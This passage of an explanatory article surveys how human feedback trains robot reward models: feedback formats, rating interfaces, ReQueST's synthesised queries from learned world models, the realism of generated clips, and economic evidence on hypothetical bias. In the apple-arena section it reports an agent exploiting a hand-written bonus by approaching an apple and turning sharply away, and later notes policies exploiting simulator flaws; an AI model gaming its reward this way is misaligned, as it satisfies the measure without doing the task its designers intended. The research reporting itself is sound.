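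The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for choices alone. This favours explanations when the number of choices is the same, but not necessarily when the viewer's time is the same, because writing explanations takes time. In simulated tests, 200 choices with explanations produced faster learning than 400 without, though a program supplied the explanations and always mentioned the relevant feature.

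GPT-4 often misread raters. Judged against a human's reading, it identified the right features 86% of the time and the right sentiment 77%. In about 12% of cases it reported a feature that the rater had not mentioned. Holk and colleagues point out that most errors still agreed with the robot's general goal, which they had described in the prompt. Such errors do less harm when everyone wants roughly the same thing, but they could replace an unusual rater's opinion with a typical one. Any reason that doesn't concern one of the three listed features is lost.

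### Helping people see the difference

Another option is to keep the pairwise choice and improve the interface. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first studied how 12 people compared clips of a simulated robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. Participants found it hard to decide what mattered. One thought knocking the can over was serious until he saw the robot pick it up anyway. Another missed a small collision with the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

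One interface for comparing pairs of robot clips has buttons that jump to important moments, such as collisions and the point where the robot releases the can. Charts show each clip's most unusual feature, which may be something the video doesn't show, such as contact force. The first pairs cover a wide range of behaviour, so raters know what to expect before they have to judge subtle differences. About once every ten pairs, the system repeats an earlier pair. It praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

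Forty-two new participants each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. Half used the full interface and half used a plain one with two videos and a progress bar. People with the full interface gave the same answer to 89% of the repeats and took about 16 seconds per pair, compared with 79% and about 12 seconds for those with the plain one. The two groups reported similar mental effort and confidence, but the full interface was less boring.

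If we ignore ties and assume each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, these figures imply that errors fell from about 12% to 6%. But raters can be consistent for bad reasons. A chart that highlights speed may lead someone to choose the faster robot every time, even if she wouldn't otherwise have cared about speed. Lyu and colleagues measured the labels and the raters' experience, so it isn't clear whether the more consistent labels would have trained a better robot.

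### Which format wins?

The broadest comparison so far, by Metz and colleagues, used simulated feedback instead of human raters. It tested six kinds of feedback (ratings, pairwise choices, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions) on ten tasks, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. A *description* here assigns a value to a type of situation, such as "being upright and moving forward is worth 3 points".

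Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Descriptions were also less affected than ratings and pairwise choices when the researchers added errors. However, a program created the descriptions, up to 10,000 of them, by grouping similar situations and averaging their true rewards. No person could supply that many with similar accuracy.

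Which feedback format ranks best can also depend on whether researchers compare the accuracy of the reward models or the behaviour of the agents trained on them. Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, agents did nearly as well as experts even though the reward models agreed less with the true reward than on the other walking tasks.

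Different methods do best when studies measure human effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants completed a questionnaire in about four minutes and gave feedback in their own words in about six. The pairwise method required 153 comparisons, and participants were severely fatigued and had finished only about 41 when they reached the 30-minute limit. This was a harsh test of pairwise choice because it included every possible pair instead of selecting useful ones.

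People reported much less physical effort when making pairwise choices than when physically teaching a robot. *Asking Smarter Questions* compares the workload reported by 12 people who answered queries accompanied by explanations with data from an earlier study by Merker and others, in which 12 different people corrected a robot by moving its arm. On a standard questionnaire, the average score for physical demand was 3.8 for queries and 31.7 for moving the arm. There was no sign that the queries took more mental effort.

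### Richer answers, new mistakes

People use rating scales differently, which causes a problem that choices largely avoid. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of clips, and some used certain rating classes for only one clip. Suppose one rater's 7 means the same as another's 5. If the more generous rater sees most of the clips in which the robot is clumsy, the reward model may learn to reward clumsiness. In a pairwise comparison, each rater judges both clips by her own standard, so her generosity cancels out.

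The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, which keeps different people's rating scales from being mixed but can't correct a scale that drifts as someone gets tired. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark scores. The researchers interpret this as evidence of preferences that the benchmark misses, but some of the differences could equally be inconsistency.

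When raters report how strongly they prefer a clip, their certainty can be confused with the size of the difference. A rater may be certain that one clip is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better. The Bradley-Terry rule represents both certainty and size with one number, the gap between the clips' total rewards. If she sets the weight to 0.95 because she is certain of a trivial difference, the reward model will learn that the difference is large.

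Event marks can make an agent short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues warn that people may mark a necessary step as a mistake because it looks like one at the time. For example, a robot may seem to be undoing its work when it has to take a clean glass out of the rack to make room for a large plate. If raters keep marking this as a failure, the robot may learn never to do it.

Asking for more detail can still be worth the extra effort. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) give the example of a robot that may break a vase on a carpet or on a hard floor, which they treat as mild and severe harms respectively. Both count as equally bad if people can only approve or disapprove, but if people can also say how severe the harm is, the robot can learn to prefer the carpet when it can't avoid both.

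Their method switches between formats during training based on how well the robot has learned from each one, how likely the person is to answer in it and how much effort it requires. It also occasionally tries formats it has rarely used. They tested it only in simulation and assumed that people's answers are always accurate, but real error rates may depend on the format. In the user study in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants had unlimited time to compare two trajectories, but when they gave demonstrations the agent moved six steps a second and kept sliding if they hesitated. An algorithm that treats both kinds of answer as equally reliable could ask for the kind that people get wrong more often.

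## Can people judge behaviour that never happened?

To record the table robot dropping a wine glass, someone has to let it drop one. That is acceptable for a glass, but nobody can collect clips of a delivery robot running into a child this way. Rare situations cause a milder problem. If the robot almost never encounters a glass balanced on a stack of plates, raters may never see one, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other clips.

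Generating the clip with a *dynamics model* avoids both problems. A dynamics model is a learned simulator that predicts what the environment does after each action. Recent papers often call it a *world model* and call a run generated inside it a *rollout*. People can then judge an accident that never happened, and a program can search for the situations whose labels would be most useful.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train is heading for several people, and the conductor can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Some people would divert it to reduce the harm, while others would refuse to redirect it at anyone. When one track is empty, both groups give the same answer. Only their answers to the rare case with people on both tracks, and more on the current one, can tell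 them apart.

### How ReQueST makes a query

Reddy and others called their method *ReQueST*, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It has five steps:

1. The agent acts at random, with nobody giving feedback, and a dynamics model learns from the recordings.
2. A program uses the dynamics model to synthesise trajectories that would be useful to label.
3. The user labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
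4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the program returns to step 2 until the user is satisfied with what they have learned.
5. The agent plans with the dynamics model, choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

Each label has a fixed value. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the networks give a step a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. This is less than the 0 for a neutral step, so the agent would choose the neutral step instead.

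In each round, the program creates a separate query for each of four aims. The examples below come from a car-racing game.

| Aim | What the program looks for | Example | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Disagreement between the networks | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | The answer is likely to change the reward model |
| High predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model scores highly | The car follows the road round a bend | The user can correct scores that are too high |
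| Low predicted reward | Behaviour the reward model scores poorly | The car leaves the road as fast as it can | The data will include more examples of danger |
| Novel | Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stays still | The labels will cover a wider range of behaviour |

High-reward queries can expose a faulty reward model before the agent acts on it. In a navigation task, a point had to reach a goal region on a square map. The starting examples showed it moving up and to the right into the goal, so the reward model predicted that moving further that way would also be good. The program therefore placed the point in the far corner, the user labelled this neutral, and the reward model stopped making the mistake.

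### Realistic or informative?

A search for useful trajectories can end up with ones that make no sense. To limit this, ReQueST chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves one of the four aims. p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood according to the learned model, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how much this likelihood matters. The likelihood covers the starting situation and the result of each action, but not the choice of action. A reckless swing of the robot's arm therefore does not lower the likelihood, but an implausible result of the swing does.

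This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice might work for the table robot. The last three columns give the total score for each λ.

| Candidate clip | J | log p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm lifts a glass and puts it down | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | **−3** |
| The arm knocks the glass off the table | 4 | −6 | 4 | **1** | −8 |
| The glass sinks through the tabletop | 5 | −20 | **5** | −5 | −35 |

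When λ is 0, the rater sees a glass sink through solid wood, and it is hard to say what a robot would learn from her judgement of that. When λ is 0.5, she sees the accident that nobody wanted to stage. When λ is 2, she sees an ordinary lift, which a real recording could have shown her.

The best setting varied between tasks. In the racing game, clips made with λ = 0 looked less realistic, and the search for novelty sent the car to the white void at the edge of the map. Even high values of λ produced incomprehensible clips at first. Reddy and colleagues got the best results in this game by starting each clip from a real observation and letting the program choose only the actions, while the dynamics model predicted what would happen.

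In the navigation task, by contrast, λ = 0 was essential. Each query showed a single step, and the program could put the point anywhere on the map, even if this meant an impossible jump. The jump did no harm because the simulated user looked only at where the point landed. But a person who saw a car jump across a city might well be unsure what to judge.

### What ReQueST achieved with simulated users

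All of ReQueST's users were simulated. In the navigation and racing tasks, a program labelled the steps using the true reward function.

During training for the navigation task, the agent started near the goal. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, close to a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained on real trajectories detected none of them, because the agent had rarely gone near the trap in training. Agents trained with those models failed 75% of the time.

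The researchers designed this test to favour imagined behaviour. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse. The racing game is a fairer test, since training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST still outperformed the other methods, mostly because they produced repetitive clips that rarely showed unsafe driving. Removing the low-reward queries hurt ReQueST's performance in this game more than removing any other kind of query.

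ReQueST doesn't make training completely safe, because an agent exploring at random in step 1 may reach unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues point out that one dynamics model can be used for many later tasks, so the risk need not be repeated for each one, and that recordings of people acting safely could replace the random exploration.

### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, followed that suggestion and also used real people to judge the clips. Their agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button.

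Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena. They were told to go everywhere and look at everything, but not to fall off. A dynamics model trained on the 15,000 recordings could generate low-resolution video. Contractors then spent 10 hours on reward sketching. They drew curves for 500 clips of random actions, then for 200 clips in which a program had chosen the actions to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible.

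The resulting agent ate about two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. All of these falls were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned from the true reward and ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its attempts.

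The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the dynamics model and collected new sketches. The new agent was about as safe as the original. This is possible because a clip can show the edge getting closer even if the dynamics model was trained without any falls, and contractors gave the lowest score to any frame in which the agent was too close to the edge. The method wouldn't work for a danger that gives no warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens.

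The researchers also told contractors how to score the clips on a scale from −10 to 10: 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 if one was far away, 5 if it was close, 10 if it was very close, and −10 near the edge. The study therefore tested whether people can label generated clips well enough to train a competent agent. It could not show whether such clips can be used to learn what people want, because the researchers had already chosen the score for each situation.

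The sketches didn't cover the whole task. They rewarded being near an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus for when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when the agent ate an apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.

### Consequences that would not follow

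Even a blurred or badly framed recording shows events that took place, but a generated clip can show something that would never happen. In the apple experiment, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors had to score a clip 0 if it was too distorted to follow, and to treat an apple that vanished and came back as a new one. These rules made the labels more consistent, but the predicted rewards still rose and fell as the apples flickered.

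Errors that look plausible are harder to deal with. Suppose the table robot closes its gripper just beside a glass, and the simulator shows the glass rising anyway. The rater likes what she sees. She has judged the clip correctly, but a real glass would still be on the table. (This can happen even if people judge imagined events exactly as they judge real ones.)

How much harm this does depends on what the reward model learns. If it learns that a glass held securely in the gripper is good, it has learned something true. If it has to divide the credit for a whole clip among the clip's steps, it may give some to the missed grasp. If the agent plans with the same simulator, it may choose the missed grasp however good the reward model is, because the simulator predicts that the glass will rise.

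*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, calls the missing property *outcome preservation*. A rollout has it if it ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have. A viewer therefore has to judge both whether the robot succeeded in the video and whether to trust that result.

### How realistic are generated clips now?

Video world models now generate much better pictures, but they still make this kind of error. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took recorded robot movements, changed where the arm ended up, and had six models generate what would happen next. Two were versions of their own model. Three people inspected each of the 960 videos without knowing which model had produced it.

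The share of videos judged by majority vote to show an implausible interaction, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, ranged from 54% for the worst model to 6% for the final version of DreamTrue. An earlier version of DreamTrue had a rate of 48%, so realism can vary greatly even between versions of one model.

A video can also look plausible but show the wrong movement. A model called GE-Sim 2.0 had implausible interactions in only 7.5% of its videos, but its gripper followed the commanded path less closely than DreamTrue's (0.78 against 0.88, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). A rater who sees only the video can't notice this, because she doesn't know the commands.

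Li and colleagues also tested whether people could tell success from failure. Four policies made 240 attempts at two-armed tasks in a conventional physics simulator, and 144 failed. Two world models then recreated each attempt from its first images and its actions, and people judged the recreations.

| World model | Failures that people judged successful | Successes that people judged failed |
|---|---|---|
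| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 |

These counts may include viewers' mistakes as well as the models' errors. DreamTrue's training data included recordings from this physics simulator, which may have helped it.

False successes matter most when they become training data. *Ctrl-World* (2025) reports that a robot policy improved on unfamiliar objects and instructions after fine-tuning on successful trajectories that the world model generated. In the test by Li and colleagues, people judged 109 of Ctrl-World's rollouts successful, and 26 of those came from failed attempts. If someone had used these judgements to select training examples, about a quarter would have taught the robot actions that fail.

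One cause of world models' bias towards success is that robot recordings mostly show success. According to *WMPO* (2025), a world model trained only on expert demonstrations can't simulate failures, and fine-tuning it on the policy's own attempts helps. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds recordings of near-successes, because world models struggle to show failures that result from small errors in the robot's actions. But in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), where an AI model judged the videos, two world models made successful attempts look like failures more often than the reverse.

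Physical contact is another source of error. *WorldGym* (2025) includes a rollout in which a stove turns red before the gripper switches it on. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that small errors can quickly grow into hallucinations when a policy reacts to the generated images, because the policy then bases its next action on an image that is already wrong.

Comparing overall success rates can make world models look more reliable for training reward models than they are. In *RoboScape* (2025), people judged rollouts of one policy at different stages of its training, and the success rates correlated at 0.953 with those in the original simulator. But false successes and false failures can cancel out in an average. DreamTrue's overall success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high, even though 23 of the 240 judgements were wrong. A reward model learns from individual clips, so errors that cancel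 out in a success rate can still harm its training.

Good agreement may also disappear when the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give wrong results for a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. ReQueST's high-reward queries could have the same problem, because a search for behaviour with a high predicted reward may find flaws in the simulator as well as in the reward model.

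### Asking whether a clip looks real

Recent studies mostly use human judgements of rollouts to evaluate policies or improve the simulator, not to teach a robot its task. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates why the question people answer matters with two routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by clipping through a wall. If a rater is asked which route is better at the task, she may choose the shortcut, and the reward model will learn to score it highly. She may choose the longer route if asked which is more physically realistic, and that answer can help correct the simulator.

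RENEW uses the Bradley-Terry rule to predict which of two clips a rater will find more realistic, but replaces each clip's total reward with its log-likelihood under the dynamics model. If a clip of a shortcut through a wall has a log-likelihood of −1 and a clip of a longer route around it has −3, the rater is predicted to choose the shortcut 88% of the time. When the rater chooses the longer route, training makes the simulator less likely to generate movement through walls.

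A yes-or-no comparison contains little information about how a whole environment works. A dynamics model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as it could from 1,000 recorded steps. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons focused on places where the model was uncertain raised its accuracy from 88% to 97%. A program that knew the correct outcomes made all the comparisons, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues have yet to test the method with people.

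Li and colleagues collected human labels of visible defects in about 44,900 videos and used many of them to train a reward model for realism. Training DreamTrue against this reward model reduced implausible interactions from 48% to 6%. However, the researchers warn that when something blocks the camera's view, their method may reward an interaction that looks right but is physically wrong.

Another approach is to compare generated clips with real ones. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), annotators score real and generated robot videos in random order, at the same resolution and without labels showing which is which. If a policy then succeeds more often in the generated videos, the annotators' attitude to artificial video is unlikely to explain the difference.

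People can also judge only real attempts. *VLAW* (2026) records whether each real attempt succeeded and uses these labels to train an AI model that judges whether a video shows success. This avoids asking people to interpret generated clips, but it requires letting the robot fail in real attempts.

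## Do people judge a clip as they would judge the real event?

Even if a clip of the table robot is perfectly accurate, a rater who sees the robot break a glass doesn't have to sweep it up or buy a new one. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, because they often need to know what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline, and can only ask them. Most of the evidence on hypothetical bias comes from their experiments. Psychologists and roboticists have added some evidence on moral choices and on robots, but apparently nobody has yet tested for the bias in people who train reward models.

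### Measuring the gap in money

In the basic experiment, researchers ask people what they would pay for something, then have the same people, or a comparable group, actually pay. They divide the average stated amount by the average payment. If hunters say they would pay $30 for a permit and then pay $20, the ratio is 1.5. Both amounts have to come from the same procedure, because if one group writes down a figure and the other bids in an auction, the ratio also includes the difference between writing and bidding.

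Results differ a good deal from one product to another. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, describe early experiments in which people consistently overstated what they would pay for hunting permits, and another in which stated values for pints of strawberries matched what people paid. (Even the strawberries are in dispute, since a later analysis of the same data found an average overstatement of 58%.)

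A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many such experiments. An influential one by List and Gallet (2001) covered 29 studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three. Murphy and colleagues rechecked the data and found that some of the conclusions were fragile. For example, List and Gallet had reported that people overstated more when naming a price for giving something up than for getting it. That difference depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had also used different procedures for the stated and the real amounts.

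A later field experiment supports the doubt. In *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, Penn and Hu (2021) asked people what they would accept in exchange for a container of honey and found no significant difference between hypothetical and real offers.

Murphy and colleagues then assembled their own data from 28 studies that used the same procedure to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The 83 ratios of stated to actual payment had a mean of 2.60 but a median of 1.35. They ranged from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said, to 25.08. The ten largest averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54.

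Later reviews have covered more studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies, and a university press release about it, Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), reports an average overstatement of about twofold. Kanya (2019) found that stated amounts were on average 3.2 times actual ones, but the estimate fell to 1.79 in a statistical model that pooled the ratios.

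| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Stated amount divided by actual payment |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 ratios from 28 studies | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | About 2 on average |
| Kanya | Ratios from 0.7 to 11.8 | Mean 3.2, pooled estimate 1.79 |

In half of the comparisons that Murphy and colleagues collected, people overstated what they would pay by 35% or less. The popular summary that people say double what they would pay therefore describes the average fairly well but exaggerates the error in a typical experiment. In a few experiments people overstated by far more, and the researchers could not find a pattern that explained which ones.

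The best predictor they found was the size of the stated amount. Their simplest model predicts that people who say they would pay $7.18 will actually pay $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, while people who say they would pay $26.55 will pay $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. The higher ratio for larger amounts is probably partly arithmetic, because exaggerating an amount also makes it larger.

The "real" payments in the studies that Penn and Hu analysed are also an imperfect standard. They come from experiments that try to imitate real life, for example by setting up a classroom like a shop, and participants sometimes know that researchers are watching. Hu told Crane that the true gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

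### Choosing between options

The closest thing in economics to rating clips is a *choice experiment*, since people don't name prices in either. They choose between options that differ in several ways, such as two bus journeys with different fares and travel times. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature matters from many such choices, much as a reward model does.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Experiments on health often found negligible bias, while experiments on consumer goods and transport usually found significant bias. Experiments on the environment gave mixed results.

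In many of the studies in the review, people overstated how much they would pay in total, or how often they would buy anything, but their trade-offs between features were about right. In a study of beach visits, for example, people's answers gave a biased estimate of how many trips they would make but a reliable estimate of how their demand would respond to changes in cost. This pattern matters more for reward models than any of the ratios.

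A rater who chooses between two clips is making a trade-off, such as how many seconds she would wait to avoid one knock against a glass. She can't reply that she would rather not have a robot, so exaggerated enthusiasm for robots would do no damage. If the pattern from economics holds, her judgement of the trade-off may be fairly accurate.

The trade-offs match only after the analyst allows for a difference of *scale*, meaning that choices may be more predictable in one setting than in the other. Suppose a reward model fitted to clips gives −1 for each second of waiting and −4 for each knock, while one fitted to real choices gives −2 and −8. The real choices are more consistent, but a knock is as bad as four seconds of waiting in both models. Multiplying every reward by two does not change which behaviour scores best, so this mismatch does not harm the robot's training.

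The evidence is less clear on whether asking people to choose reduces bias in itself. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies that did this, as did Penn and Hu, but Haghani and colleagues cite two other meta-analyses that disagree. One of those found that indirect methods, such as choice experiments, overstated payments more than direct questions did.

How closely people's survey answers match their real choices also depends on what they are choosing. In one of the experiments that Haghani and colleagues review, people overstated how much they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias when they chose a voucher for themselves. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and that in a survey they can do so for free. Another experiment found a similar difference between planting trees in public places and buying a private good.

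If this explanation is right, a rater's choices about how fast a robot stacks plates should be more trustworthy than her choices about how considerately it treats strangers. She can say "I'd always want it to wait for the old man" without giving anything up, and the answer reflects well on her. Paying someone for real choices may not remove the problem, because giving real money to a good cause also feels good.

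### When somebody could get hurt

Experiments on harm have found large differences between real and hypothetical choices, in both directions. In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people money that they could keep or give up. The more they kept, the worse the electric shocks another person would receive. Participants did not know that this person was working with the experimenters. They kept much more of the money than people who only read about the situation said they would keep.

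In a second study, the researchers added details to the imaginary situation, and people's answers moved closer to what others had done in the real one. This is mildly encouraging for clips, which show a rater far more than a written description would. It also suggests that some of the original difference arose because people had to imagine the missing details, and that the lack of real consequences doesn't explain all of it.

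*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) staged a version of the trolley problem. Participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They believed that the five mice would soon receive a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. 84% of these participants pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group, who only imagined the situation, said they would press it.

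FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people behaved worse than they had said they would. In the mouse study, people who faced a real decision were more willing to do harm to prevent a greater harm, and philosophers disagree about whether that is worse behaviour. No single correction would fix both results, because the first would require making people's answers more selfish and the second would require making them more willing to sacrifice one mouse for five.

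Bostyn and colleagues also reported that people's answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button. But those dilemmas mostly concerned killing people, while the button concerned hurting mice, and someone could consistently refuse to sacrifice a man yet shock a mouse. The comparison between real and imagined mice is fairer, but each condition had different participants, and some of those who faced real mice may have suspected that a university would not let them hurt animals.

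Both experiments also differ from clip judging in that the participants did the harm themselves, and may have worried about guilt or about what the experimenter would think. A rater watching a robot act is more like a bystander, and neither study measured how bystanders' judgements change when the victim is real.

### Robots on a screen and in the room

Showing people a video of a robot is much cheaper than bringing them to one, so roboticists have a practical reason to compare the two. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006) had a robot fetch an object and approach a person from different directions. Each participant experienced this both live and on video, and their preferences and opinions in the two settings agreed moderately to highly.

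This was a small pilot study, and using the same people twice may have inflated the agreement. Haghani and colleagues describe an economics experiment in which hypothetical bias was smaller when the same people made both the hypothetical and the real choices, perhaps because they wanted to appear consistent. A person who has just said she dislikes a robot coming straight at her may likewise feel obliged to say so again.

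Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, found that people responded similarly to a humanoid robot in the room and one on a live video feed on some measures but not others. The robot helped them move books around. They greeted it and cooperated with it readily in both cases, but when it was in the room they gave it more personal space and were more likely to obey an odd request.

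The personal-space result should worry anyone who trains a robot from clips. A rater might approve of a clip in which the table robot's arm passes 20 centimetres from a diner's face, but lean away when the arm comes that close to her own. This is a guess, because the experiment measured how people behaved around the robot, not how they rated its behaviour.

People's own behaviour may not show what they want from a machine. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) recorded how people drove in a simulator and later had them ride in simulated autonomous cars with different driving styles. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than they thought.

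A person may sensibly want a car to drive differently when she is a passenger, because a driver knows when she is about to brake and can feel the wheel, while a passenger has to trust whoever is in control. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference as hypothetical bias and "correct" her stated preference to match her driving. Training the car on recordings of her driving would have given her a car she liked less, so in this case it was better to ask her what she wanted.

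The study can't show what the participant would prefer on a real motorway, because a crash in a simulator can't hurt her. A real passenger might want an even more cautious car, or might lose patience with the caution after a month of commuting.

### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

People also change their choices when they know that an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a dollar out of ten, but many people refuse such offers because they seem unfair.

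Participants who believed they were training an AI refused unfair offers more often, even though this lost them money and even when they would never encounter the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same researchers, reports the effect across five studies. According to WashU, where the researchers work, each study involved roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, and participants kept refusing unfair offers even after they learned that the training had ended.

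The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. The most obvious explanation is that people were trying to teach the AI to be fair, but in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that they may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments on whether people change their choices by instinct or after deliberation.

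Hypothetical bias can't explain these results, because the money was real in every condition. Participants already had a stake in each choice, and its effect on the AI gave them another reason to choose one way. Typical survey respondents have the opposite problem, because little depends on their answers.

Whether the change is an error depends on what the AI is for. The altered choices are misleading training data for an AI that should predict how people play the ultimatum game, but they may be better than the original choices for an AI that should play as people think one ought to. Raters of clips are in the second situation because they are asked which behaviour is better for the robot, so a rater who thinks about what the robot will learn is arguably doing her job.

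She could still exaggerate her preference. Suppose she thinks the table robot is slightly too fast and knows that her answers will train it. She might choose the slower clip every time, even when it is absurdly slow, to make the robot slow down. The reward model would be trained on each choice as if it were her real preference, and would learn that slower is always better.

### What reduces the bias

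Economists have several ways to reduce the gap between what people say they would spend and what they really spend, and most can be adapted to clips. The simplest is a warning, called *cheap talk*. Before asking the question, the researcher explains that people often overstate what they would spend, and asks respondents not to do so. Crane reports that this reduced the gap by 41%. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that warnings lowered stated values by about 20%.

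These figures are more consistent than they look. If people say they would pay $20 but actually pay $10, the gap is $10. Closing 41% of that gap lowers the stated amount by $4.10, or about 20%.

Penn and Hu found that warnings worked better when the actual bias was larger, which is some evidence that a warning doesn't just make everybody name a smaller number, whether or not they were exaggerating. But whoever writes the warning has to know which way people err. People surveyed about donations are known to promise too much, but nobody knows whether raters of clips are too tolerant of fast robots or too fond of slow ones, so it is hard to say what the warning should be.

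Another remedy is to ask people how sure they are and count an unsure yes as a no. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay $15 for a permit, and then rate their certainty from 0 to 10. If only 35 of them give a rating of 8 or more, the researcher counts the other 25 as refusals and estimates that 35% would pay. Crane reports that asking about certainty reduced the gap by 99%, but the result depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses.

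Recoding an unsure "yes" as a "no" works for payments because people who aren't sure they would buy something usually don't. But an unsure vote for clip A is no reason to think that the rater prefers clip B, so it shouldn't be recoded as a vote for B. A program could instead record it as a tie or give it less weight, which would limit the harm from guesses but wouldn't help if raters were confidently wrong in the same direction.

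Researchers can also make the answers matter. In a mild version, they emphasise that honest answers are important, and Crane gives a 95% reduction for this approach. Stronger versions attach real outcomes to the answers. In many of the environmental studies that Haghani and colleagues review, the researchers drew one of each person's choices at random and made the person pay for it. Any choice might be the one drawn, so people have a reason to take all of them seriously. Another study in the review concluded that people will answer truthfully about public goods if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

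For the table robot, a program could pick one of the rater's comparisons at random and have the robot handle her own glasses in the way she chose. This would be a good test of how much she values speed, but it couldn't be used for the clip in which the arm swings past a child's chair. The milder version, telling raters that their answers will shape a real robot, also makes the answers consequential, but Treiman and colleagues' participants changed their behaviour after being told roughly the same thing.

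The percentages for all these remedies come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so they are less certain than they seem. Comparisons within the same study are more convincing. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that reported results both with and without some correction for the bias. The average ratio was lower with the correction in all nine, and the median ratio across them fell from 2.66 to 1.18.

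### Calibrating on real outcomes

The most direct correction is to have a small group make real choices, measure how far these differ from the hypothetical ones, and adjust everyone else's answers. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Raters compare clips of the robot lifting three kinds of object slowly and quickly. For wine glasses, 60% prefer the slow lift. The engineers then install the robot in 50 homes, let each household try both speeds with its own wine glasses, and ask which speed it wants to keep. 80% of households choose the slow lift.

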